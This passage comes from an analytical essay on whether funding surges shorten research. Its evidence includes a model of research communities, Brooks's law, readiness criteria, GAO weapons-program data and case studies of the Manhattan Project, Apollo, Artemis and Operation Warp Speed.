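where N is the number of researchers. A community of 100 advances about 8 levels per unit of time, and a community of 400 about 16. Four times as many people therefore double the speed, and progress per head falls by half. Each discovery leaves nearly everyone behind, so they spend their next action catching up. With 100 researchers, only about one action in twelve is an innovation. With 10,000, it is about one in 125.

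If researchers cannot tell who is ahead and choose at random whom to learn from, a group of any size can progress at most about 1.44 times as fast as one researcher working alone, according to a formula that Nunn and colleagues derive. This limit holds even if everyone divides their time between innovating and learning in the best possible way.

These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats knowledge as a single ladder, so researchers can never work on separate problems. It also assumes that learning something takes as long as discovering it, which may not be true of teams of AI agents. Nunn and colleagues think real knowledge is more like a tree, where a new result can open several branches at once. A community that spreads over many branches should lose less time than the model predicts.

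Economists have found that research output per person fell during the 20th century as the number of researchers grew, and some conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. The model offers a second explanation, because in it output per person falls even though ideas are always equally hard to find. Nunn and colleagues also point to a 2021 study by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found slower progress per person in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields.

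### Dividing the work better

People who think extra staff can help more than this reply that the limits depend on how managers divide the work. If 100 people all have to coordinate with each other, they form 4,950 pairs. Splitting them into ten teams of ten, with only one person from each team dealing with the other teams, reduces that to 495.

On Brooks's OS/360 project, every programmer received a copy of the project workbook, which grew to over 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should instead see only how the parts connect, not how other people's parts work inside. Brooks called Parnas's proposal a "recipe for disaster" in 1975, but twenty years later he wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". By then some teams at Microsoft were assembling and testing their whole program every night, which left less testing for the end.

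Another article in Communications of the ACM goes further, calling Brooks's law a description of bad management and arguing that a competent manager can cut the time almost in proportion to the number of workers. The project records do not support that much optimism. In Armel's figures, teams with about four times as many people saved at most a quarter of the time, although a defender could say that few of those teams had such good managers.

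Work can also be divided well only if someone knows what the parts are and how they fit together. On OS/360, the architects had to work this out before the programmers could start, and involving more people did not speed it up. In research, identifying the parts may be most of the problem.

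## The view that a surge works only when the science is ready

The third view is that a crash program works only once the underlying science is known. Its supporters argue that money can speed up engineering toward a defined target but cannot make scientists discover a missing principle on schedule. They conclude that governments should fund basic research steadily and wait to launch a surge until the necessary principles have been discovered.

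D’Souza and colleagues describe readiness in technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA and the US Department of Defense use. It runs from 1, for basic research, to 9, for technology in operation. Crash programs suit the middle of the scale. Near the bottom, nobody can yet describe the product in enough detail to tell whether a contractor has delivered it. Near the top, the invention already works and people only need to adopt it. Messenger RNA vaccines were at about level 6 or 7 just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

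### Five features of a problem that suits a mission

D'Souza and colleagues call a crash program an "innovation mission". They think a problem should have five features before a government starts one.

The problem should be of national importance. A mission needs a large budget and leaders with authority over several agencies, and governments provide these only for their top priorities.

The problem should be urgent, with losses that mount every week or a deadline after which the solution loses much of its value. If it can wait, the government saves money by trying the most promising approach first. Officials and companies also give up their normal procedures for an urgent problem, but only for a while. Operation Warp Speed returned to ordinary bureaucracy within about a year.

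It should require unusual coordination between agencies and companies. A single agency can handle a simpler problem under its standard procedures.

A crash program should have a well-defined technological goal, such as 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. Such a goal keeps the staff focused and lets the government promise to pay for results. Readiness matters because engineers can rarely define one while much of the basic science is unsettled.

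Finally, the commercial market should be inadequate. Companies already have good reason to develop most profitable products, but may have little reason to hurry. A vaccine maker might get about the same price now as in five years, while the public loses a great deal by waiting.

Only the well-defined goal has much effect on whether money can shorten the work. Importance and urgency affect whether the time saved is worth its price, and the other two features affect whether the government needs to step in.

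The American missions listed in the same paper fit these features only loosely. Besides the bomb, Apollo and Warp Speed, the innovation missions are the Space Shuttle, at $266 billion in 2023 dollars, the Strategic Defense Initiative at $63 billion, GPS at $10 billion and the Human Genome Project at $7 billion. The genome project reached its goal without the urgency of a war or an epidemic. The Strategic Defense Initiative was the one clear failure among them, even though the country faced a dangerous rival and the program had a large budget.

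D'Souza and colleagues list four infrastructure missions separately because they applied existing technology. The four are the interstate highways ($700 billion), repairs to computers before the year 2000 ($183 billion), the Panama Canal ($12 billion) and the first transcontinental railroad ($2 billion). These missions provide little evidence about whether a government can speed up discovery.

### Why a country can reach the Moon and not fix its schools

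Richard Nelson, the economist who compared plans for fighter prototypes in 1961, asked in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighborhoods. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he was still contrasting great advances against disease with little progress in how people educate children.

Progress is faster in some fields than in others partly because of money. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because they expect little profit in poor countries. But Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, points out that progress is also uneven where a solution would be very profitable. He thinks the main reason is that some fields have a much stronger science behind them. When the science is weak, he calls pouring money into better practice "a poor bet, and a likely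 waste of money". He adds that scientists have often made this argument in a self-serving way, since it ends with a request for more research funds.

Nelson then argues that some sciences are stronger because the technologies they deal with are easier to experiment on. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel, and chemical engineers could try a process in a small pilot plant. They got clear results quickly, without building the full-size version, and other people could repeat the test. Each result improved the science, which then helped engineers find better designs.

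Schools offer few such opportunities. A teaching method that works in one classroom often fails in another, because the result also depends on the teacher, the other children and life at home. Researchers often cannot describe the method precisely enough for someone else to copy it. They may also need years to learn whether its effects last.

Good experiments can sometimes make up for missing theory. Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. The treatment was easy to describe and hard to get wrong, and people could see that it worked. Edison's search for a filament was similar, because each test was quick and the result was obvious. The view that a surge works only when the science is ready is therefore too narrow, because a surge may also succeed without an agreed theory if researchers can test many ideas cheaply and trust the results.

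Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, turned this reasoning into three rules for when a technical fix will work, published in the journal Nature in 2008. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules are:

- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine protects people even in a badly run health system.
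- People must be able to judge the results by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
- The research should improve a standardized technical core that already exists. For vaccination, that core is the vaccine itself, which began with folk wisdom and trial and error more than two centuries ago.

Vaccination meets all three rules, and Sarewitz and Nelson contrast it with the teaching of reading, where no method has stayed dominant. If a problem does not meet the rules, they want governments to present the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

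### Energy research after the oil shocks

The 1973 Arab oil embargo made energy a national priority in the United States. Congress reorganized energy research under a new agency, which later drew up the 1976 fusion plan, and then under the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares this effort with the two crash programs. Its cost figures are in 2008 dollars.

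| Program and fiscal years | Total cost | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research at its height, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

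For six years, energy research received as much per year as Apollo, and over 35 years it cost more in total. Yet people generally regard it as less successful. One reason is that it had no clear endpoint. Apollo would succeed when astronauts landed on the Moon and came home. Energy officials wanted a variety of fuels, commercially viable technology and less damage to the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Making liquid fuel from coal, for example, would reduce oil imports but cause more pollution.

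Energy research also had to serve many customers instead of one. The government itself used the bombs and spacecraft it paid for, and could accept almost any price. New energy technology had to attract private buyers, who could keep using oil if it was cheaper.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen. Environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration also contributed to its closure. Germany had made large amounts of motor fuel from coal during the Second World War, so the science was not the main obstacle. The corporation's failure is therefore not evidence that money cannot hurry discovery, though it is good evidence that a crash program needs a committed customer.

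### Whether anyone can judge readiness beforehand

To be useful, the criterion has to rely on signs of readiness that people can check before they commit the money, because it is easy to decide afterward that the science was ready if the project succeeded and not ready if it failed. A working prototype is one such sign, but strictly requiring one would have ruled out the atomic bomb. Nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction when President Roosevelt tentatively approved the project in January 1942. It is easier to check whether a project has a measurable target, but the target may still be out of reach. Doctors would recognize a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, but they don't know how to find one.

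Experts may also disagree about whether a theory is sound enough to build on. In one model, the most promising messenger RNA vaccine against COVID-19 had a 21.6% chance of success, while more skeptical experts thought the chance was close to zero. Two messenger RNA vaccines became the main COVID-19 vaccines used in the United States.

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose a way to score technologies in advance. Experts rate each technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a formula combines the ratings into a score. The score must be zero if any rating is zero, and a higher rating must never lower it. Multiplying the ratings would satisfy both conditions. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.36.

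Almudi and colleagues illustrate their method with dyes and energy storage, but acknowledge that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standardized core to improve. If experts had rated his work at zero on either rule, the formula would have ruled it out.

D'Souza and colleagues drew up their five features after the programs on their list had ended, so those programs cannot test the features. They also judge two possible future missions. They think Alzheimer's disease is a poor candidate for a full mission, because it may need more basic research and a successful drug would be hugely profitable anyway. They consider removing carbon dioxide from the air a good candidate, with a possible goal of a billion tons a year by 2030 at under $100 a ton. They base this on its importance, its urgency and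 the lack of a market, but they do not give a readiness level for any of the technologies, although readiness is one of their criteria.

Weapons programs provide better evidence, because auditors recorded how ready the technology was before they knew the outcome. In 2007 GAO reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programs that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in programs that began with mature ones. In 2020 it found that schedules had grown by 11.6% in programs whose engineers reviewed the design of the whole system before development, and by 46.3% in programs without that review.

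These comparisons involve few programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) examined eight recommended practices in 17 programs and linked three of the practices to significantly lower growth in costs and schedules. One of the three was proving, before development began, that all critical technologies were close to their final form. With so many practices and so few programs, some of these links could be due to chance.

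Another analysis of GAO's reports found contrary evidence. *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) followed 19 weapons programs between 2003 and 2017, and counted a technology as mature once someone had tested a prototype in an operational setting. Programs with more mature technology at the start of development tended to have larger cost overruns, even though GAO's auditors often blamed early overruns on immature technology. The auditors' explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because GAO had long recommended mature technology and was likely to look for immature technology when programs overran.

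Overruns are an imperfect measure, as they were in Glass's study of concurrency, because managers who understand their technology may make more realistic plans. To test whether readiness makes a surge more effective, researchers would need to compare the time saved by extra money in ready and unready programs.

The Pentagon's rapid programs, which are supposed to finish within five years, come a little closer to such a test. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that started between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies. Nine that began with several immature technologies made limited progress on them, and in seven of eight current programs GAO examined, the technologies were still immature. The tight deadline evidently did not make these technologies mature quickly. A fair comparison would also need the record of the 22 programs that started with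 more mature technology.

### Where the three views differ

All three views can be partly right about the same project. A program with well-understood science may still have steps that nobody can hurry, and one that lacks a key discovery may find it sooner by funding more approaches. The views differ most in what their supporters expect from a large surge and what should change their minds.

| | Money and people buy time | Some work cannot be hurried | The science must be ready |
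|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling effort | Success comes sooner, though each further doubling saves less time | Little time saved once serial steps set the pace, and possible delay if people join late | Much time saved if the principles are known, and very little if they are not |
| Usual reason a surge fails | Too little money or too few approaches | Staff had to wait for earlier steps or train newcomers | A key discovery was missing, or nobody could define the goal |
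| What to check in each case | Whether dates moved when budgets did | Which steps had to follow one another, and how long they took | What people knew and could test when the money arrived |
| Evidence against the view | A large, lasting surge with many approaches did not bring the goal nearer | Extra staff greatly shortened work that had seemed impossible to divide | A surge produced the missing discovery, or failed although experts had judged the science ready |

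## Whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo finished sooner because of the surge

Nuclear fission went from a laboratory discovery to a weapon in less than seven years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, split uranium atoms in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

The surge covered only the second half of that time. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in 1939, but it achieved little until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, realized that a bomb would need only a small amount of the right kind of uranium. They apparently wrote their memorandum on this in a few days. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*,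 Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that a well-funded program could have done the groundwork of 1939 to 1942 much faster. An earlier surge might therefore have produced a bomb sooner still.

Vannevar Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million when he asked Roosevelt to approve a larger effort. The Congressional Research Service cites another early estimate of about $148 million. The project spent about $2 billion. Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimated in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb at some point before the end of the war.

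Few of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists. About 80% of the money went to the sites that made material for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4% and employed a couple of thousand people at most.

### Plants begun before the processes worked

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 was one choice, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is barely lighter than the rest, so separating it is very slow. The other was plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. Nobody knew which would be ready first, so the project built large plants for four production methods. The costs below cover spending to the end of 1945 and come from Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

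| Method and plant | Cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion of uranium, K-25 | $512 million | No gas entered the plant until January 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium, Y-12 | $478 million | Production began in November 1943, very inefficiently |
| Thermal diffusion of uranium, S-50 | $16 million | Work began in mid-1944, to enrich uranium slightly for the other plants |
| Plutonium reactors, Hanford | $390 million | The first reactor started in September 1944 and the third in February 1945 |

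The project also relied heavily on building plants while their technology was still being developed. Builders broke ground for Y-12 in February 1943, six months before the first experimental unit ran. At K-25 the construction force peaked at over 19,600 in April 1944, while engineers were still struggling to make the metal membranes that would separate the uranium. The project had enough money to put up one of the largest buildings in the world, but K-25 could not start until the membranes were ready, and the uranium gas arrived nine months after the construction peak.

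At Hanford money clearly saved time. The government began acquiring land in February 1943, and the first reactor was running 19 months later. Britain's first large plutonium reactor, at Windscale, took 37 months from the start of construction in 1947. The Hanford reactor soon shut down because xenon, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons needed to sustain the reaction. The chemical company DuPont had built in room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, and adding that fuel overcame the xenon's effect. Without that expensive precaution, engineers might have had to rebuild the reactor.

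More reactors also meant more plutonium. Each of the three made about 190 grams a day at its planned power, and a bomb needed 6.3 kilograms. One reactor would have taken about 34 days to make enough for a bomb, while three took 11. But extra reactors could not shorten the wait for the first batch, because the fuel had to spend time in the reactor and then lose some of its radioactivity before chemists could extract the plutonium. Los Alamos began to receive plutonium from Hanford in about February 1945, more than four months after the first reactor started.

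### The switch to implosion

Los Alamos had planned to set off the plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in a gun. In the spring of 1944 it received samples from a small reactor at Oak Ridge, and Emilio Segrè's group found too much plutonium-240 in them. Atoms of plutonium-240 often split on their own, so a gun-type bomb would have blown itself apart before most of its plutonium could react.

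Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944 and reorganized the staff around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb a year later, on July 16, 1945. More physicists could not have discovered the gun's problem much earlier, because it appeared only in plutonium made in a reactor, and none had been available to test.

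Money had paid for two safeguards against such a surprise. A small group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion since 1943, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing. The gun design also still worked with uranium-235, which the Hiroshima bomb used. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had one bomb in August 1945, but few more for some months. Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August, enough for one bomb, and made another 165 kilograms by the end of the year.

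Popp and colleagues estimate that the uranium bomb took two thirds of the project's money and labor. With hindsight, the government could have skipped it and had the plutonium bomb at about the same time, for roughly a third of the price. The parallel approaches therefore saved little time, but they made it much more likely that at least one bomb would be ready, which is the benefit Scherer's model predicts.

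### How long other countries took

Germany started its Uranium Project in September 1939 but never built a working reactor. The project's budget was about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. It might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had launched an aggressive program by about mid-1940. In their view, Germany never started a bomb program. Its record therefore shows how little a small research effort achieved in six years, but not how long a moderately funded bomb program would have taken.

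The countries that later built bombs are a better comparison. The starting dates in the table are approximate because most governments had paid for some research before committing to a weapon.

| Country | Commitment to a bomb | First test | Years | Scale and advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1942 | July 1945 | 3.5 | About 485,000 people in all |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | About 600,000 people; spies inside the American project |
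| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.8 | Much smaller; some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.2 | Much smaller; a civilian atomic agency since 1945 |
| China | 1955 | October 1964 | 9 | Soviet technical help until 1960 |

The two largest efforts were also the two fastest, even though the Americans had no earlier bomb to learn from. But these countries differed in more than the scale of their efforts. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that all seven governments that committed to building a bomb before 1970 got one, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, and they needed about 17 years. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium.

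Hymans thinks the best explanation is management. The early programs mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work, while leaders in many later ones interfered. China's program fits this explanation too. Mao Zedong's government interfered almost everywhere, but the general in charge of the bomb protected his experts, and they finished three years ahead of schedule. If Hymans is right, some of the speed of the American and Soviet programs came from good management, and a smaller program with equally good managers might not have been much slower.

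Every later country also had two advantages over the Americans, the first of which was information. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, which means the spies saved two or three years. They could not save more because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

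The second advantage was knowing that a bomb was possible. The Americans had to back several methods in case some failed, while Britain and France could concentrate on plutonium. Governments were also much easier to persuade to fund a bomb program after Hiroshima. Nobody has measured how much time this knowledge saved, but one to three years is a reasonable guess for a country like Britain, whose scientists had also learned a good deal at Los Alamos.

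### How many years the bomb surge saved

If the United States had still begun in January 1942 but worked at Britain's pace, and had needed one to three more years to learn what the British already knew when they started, its first test would have come between late 1948 and late 1950. The surge would then have saved three to five years.

But perhaps no government would have begun before the war ended. Other major powers had considered a bomb but expected it to be enormously expensive and to come too late to affect the fighting. A country that launched an all-out effort at the start of 1946, at the Soviet pace but without spies, would have needed six or seven years. A slower effort might have taken until late 1954. On these assumptions, the surge saved six and a half to nine years.

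A range of three to nine years is therefore plausible, with about five as a central estimate. Much of the uncertainty is about when a government would have decided to try. The top of the range may be too low, because all the programs in the comparison were national priorities. If the work had been left to a few university laboratories with small grants, the bomb might have taken much longer.

### Apollo's money, staff and head start

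President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969. NASA's original budget request for fiscal year 1962, which began in July 1961, included $29.5 million for Apollo. Congress finally approved $160 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* gives the funding for later years, in the dollars of the time.

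| Fiscal year | Apollo funding, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 1 |
| 1962 | 160 |
| 1963 | 617 |
| 1964 | 2,244 |
| 1965 | 2,615 |
| 1966 | 2,967 |
| 1967 | 2,916 |
| 1968 | 2,556 |
| 1969 | 2,025 |

Funding peaked three years before the landing. These figures leave out most buildings and NASA salaries. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* includes them and puts the total at $25.8 billion by 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That is well above the estimates of Congress's researchers and of D'Souza and colleagues, partly because The Planetary Society adjusts for inflation with NASA's own price index for aerospace projects.

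NASA grew from 10,000 civil servants in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Its contractors' staff grew from 36,500 to 376,700 between 1960 and 1965, as American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports. The agency spent over $2.2 billion on new facilities during the decade, 90% of it before 1966.

Kennedy's program built on earlier work. NASA had considered a crewed Moon landing as early as 1959 and paid for early studies in 1960. A company was already developing the F-1 engine that later powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and a smaller Saturn rocket was within months of its first flight. But the United States had only 15 minutes of experience with people in space, from Alan Shepard's flight three weeks before Kennedy's speech. No spacecraft had docked with another, and some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface.

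### The flights that had to come in order

NASA could learn some of what it needed for Apollo only by flying missions. It launched 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts their cost at about $12 billion in today's money. The first six probes in the Ranger series all failed, and the seventh sent back close-up pictures in July 1964. On ten crewed Gemini flights in 1965 and 1966, astronauts learned to dock, work outside the spacecraft and live in space for up to two weeks. NASA flew these missions while contractors were still building the Apollo spacecraft, so the time spent learning did not delay it.

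The last tests had to happen one after another. The Saturn V first flew, without a crew, in November 1967. Apollo 7 tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 took three astronauts around the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March, and in May Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing.

Money shortened the gaps between these flights. When Apollo 7 came down, the rocket for Apollo 8 was on the launch pad, the one for Apollo 9 was in the assembly building and NASA had taken delivery of the lander for Apollo 10, according to a speech published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026). The Moon landing came nine months after Apollo 7. A program with less money would probably have needed the same tests, but it might have had to wait for each new rocket.

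Money did much less to speed up Apollo after an accident. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed the three astronauts preparing for the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA was at the height of its funding, yet it needed more than 20 months to redesign the spacecraft and fly a crew.

### The Soviet attempt

The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, so it did not lack the basic science. But its government did not approve a landing program until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and it spent much less than the United States. Rival designers also competed for the money. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, disagreed with Sergei Korolev over what fuel the Moon rocket should burn and refused to supply the engines. Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines and used 30 smaller engines in the first stage.

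The Soviet moon program never built a ground stand for firing its rocket's whole first stage, to save time and money, so the engineers had to find the stage's faults in flight. All four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed while the first stage was firing, and the government gave up on the rocket in 1974. NASA had built a test site in Mississippi for its Saturn rockets. The comparison supports the idea that more spending shortens the time to a goal, though better organization might have helped the Soviets as much as more money.

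### Artemis, a landing program without a surge

NASA is now trying to return to the Moon on a smaller budget. Its Artemis program began with a presidential directive in December 2017. Artemis has received an average of about $6 billion a year, while Apollo peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money. Dreier projects that Artemis will have cost $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo. NASA also lost about a fifth of its civil servants in 2025.

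Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back in April 2026, according to *Artemis III refocused on docking trials ahead of 2028 lunar landing*. Artemis III was supposed to land next, but in February Isaacman acknowledged that a 2028 landing was unrealistic without another preparatory flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program*. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit and practice docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building, much as Apollo 9 tested its lander. In October 2026 NASA was aiming to launch it in summer 2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA still hoped to land in 2028 and planned to choose between the landers after testing them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve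 shot at 2028 moon landing*.

If NASA keeps to that date, Artemis will have taken more than ten years, compared with eight for Apollo, despite half a century of advances in technology. Dreier emphasizes that Apollo got a large sum early, when engineers had the hardest problems to solve, while Artemis got about the same amount each year. Isaacman puts more of the blame on bureaucracy and on attempts to please too many suppliers, and denies that more time and money make the work safer or more achievable. An audit gives his complaint some support, finding that contracts for Artemis hardware that NASA has since canceled had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*, 2026).

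China's program has also moved more slowly than Apollo. China first sent an astronaut into space in 2003, and Isaacman expects it to be able to land people on the Moon within about three years, which would be roughly 26 years after its first crewed flight. The United States took eight years, though China had no comparable deadline for most of those 26 years.

### How many years the Apollo surge saved

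NASA's earlier plans are a good guide to what would have happened without Kennedy's decision. A long-range plan from December 1959 put a crewed Moon landing sometime after 1970, and President Eisenhower never approved a landing.

Apollo's yearly funding up to June 1969 adds up to $16.1 billion. If NASA had received a steady $1 billion a year for Apollo, slightly more than its whole budget for 1961, it would have spent that sum by 1977, or by 1972 at $1.5 billion a year. This assumes that a slower program would have needed the same total, though it might have wasted less on haste and more on overhead. The surge therefore plausibly saved between three and ten years, if the country would have gone to the Moon anyway.

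Without the race against the Soviet Union, the first Moon landing might have come decades later, or might still not have happened. Most of that delay would have come from a lack of political interest rather than slower engineering. The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since.

### What each view gets right

Extra money and manpower did shorten the time needed to build the plants, rockets and test sites. Brooks's warnings about hiring mattered less than one might expect because most of the new workers did construction or factory work, which was easy to divide. NASA's contractors multiplied their staff by ten in five years, far faster than the 30% a year that Vyssotsky thought a large project could sustain. Such growth was still wasteful. At Hanford, DuPont hired over 94,000 people to maintain an average workforce of 22,500.

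The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had more money than they could use to speed up work on their hardest problems, such as the membranes at K-25 or the redesign after the Apollo fire. But managers did shorten some sequences that looked fixed. NASA's engineers had planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, decided that all three stages should fly together on the first launch. The decision was risky, but it worked and removed several test flights from the schedule.

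The readiness view is harder to judge, because the two programs began with different amounts of knowledge. NASA's initial estimate for Apollo was about $20 billion, fairly close to the final cost, which suggests that its engineers mostly knew what they had to build. Bush's guess at the cost of the bomb was too low by a factor of five. When the project began, the physicists had no working chain reaction and did not know about the trouble with plutonium. The surge paid for the research that filled those gaps, which counts against a strict version of the readiness view.

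Kennedy also chose the Moon partly because it seemed achievable. In April 1961 he asked which space program was likely to produce dramatic results and gave the United States a chance of winning. Apollo's success is therefore weaker evidence about goals that experts do not yet know how to reach.

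## Where Operation Warp Speed saved time

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. British regulators authorized a vaccine from the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech 326 days later, on December 2. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, when more than a third of that time had passed and several vaccines were already in human trials.

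A new vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to the review article *COVID-19 vaccines*. *From Bench to the Clinic* reports that the mumps vaccine took four years and the chickenpox vaccine 28.

Researchers usually test a vaccine's safety on fewer than 100 volunteers in phase 1, try it on up to a few hundred in phase 2, and measure how well it protects thousands in phase 3. The table compares the usual timeline with the fastest vaccines of 2020. Most of its figures come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The figure for the usual research and design time comes from *Preparing for COVID-19 exit strategies*.

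| Stage | Usual time | Fastest vaccines in 2020 | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 2–5 years | 2 days | Earlier research |
| Animal studies | 18–30 months | 63 days from design to first volunteer | Overlap with human trials; data from similar vaccines |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Rarely much less than a year each | 13–19 weeks in all | Combined or overlapping phases |
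| Phase 3 | 26–48 months | About 4 months | Fast enrollment; common infection |
| Regulatory review | 12 months | Less than a month | Regulators saw data early and gave it priority |
| Waiting between steps | About 12 months | Less than 3 weeks | Quicker decisions |
| Factories | Months or years, mostly after approval | Started during trials | Public money and purchase orders |

### A head start from earlier research

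Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the design of their vaccine on January 13, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown them that they should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Researchers also knew how to hold the protein in the shape that provokes the best immune response.

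In 2016 the US government awarded Moderna up to $125 million for messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against Zika. CEPI had committed up to $19 million to Oxford University's vaccine technology for use against MERS and two other diseases. BioNTech already had a plant that made experimental cancer treatments, so it produced its first trial batches in a week instead of several months.

Companies also saved time by overlapping and shortening steps. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that at least half of the six Warp Speed companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 results before starting phase 3, but this time it spent three weeks.

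Pfizer saved more time by combining phases. It gave its first volunteers the vaccine on April 23, over five weeks after Moderna, but tested several candidates and doses at once. Both companies began phase 3 on July 27.

### Why the large trials were short

Pfizer enrolled 30,000 people in 54 days. But a phase 3 trial has to continue until enough volunteers fall ill to show a difference between the vaccine and a placebo. Suppose 15,000 people receive the placebo and researchers need 150 of them to fall ill. This takes two months if 0.5% fall ill each month, and twenty months if 0.05% do. Money can pay for a bigger trial, but the infection rate depends on the epidemic. AstraZeneca, which made Oxford's vaccine, ran trials in Brazil and South Africa because cases were low in the Northern Hemisphere at the time.

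The vaccines also worked unusually well. Pfizer's and Moderna's both prevented about 95% of cases, and researchers need fewer cases to detect such a large effect.

Nobody could shorten the follow-up, because US regulators wanted most volunteers observed for at least two months after their second dose, which came three or four weeks after the first. The gap between doses and the observation period together account for nearly three of the four months.

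The follow-up could have started earlier, though. In *Vaccines at Velocity*, Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023) estimate that companies could have had the required safety data by late August if they had begun large safety trials sooner. Proof that the vaccines worked might have come from larger early trials, or from deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus, which could take as little as eight weeks. Więcek and colleagues calculate that vaccinating 30 to 90 days earlier would have prevented 53,000 to 130,000 deaths in the United States by July 2021. They call the fastest timeline very ambitious, and they leave out any harm from approving a less safe vaccine.

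### What backing six candidates bought

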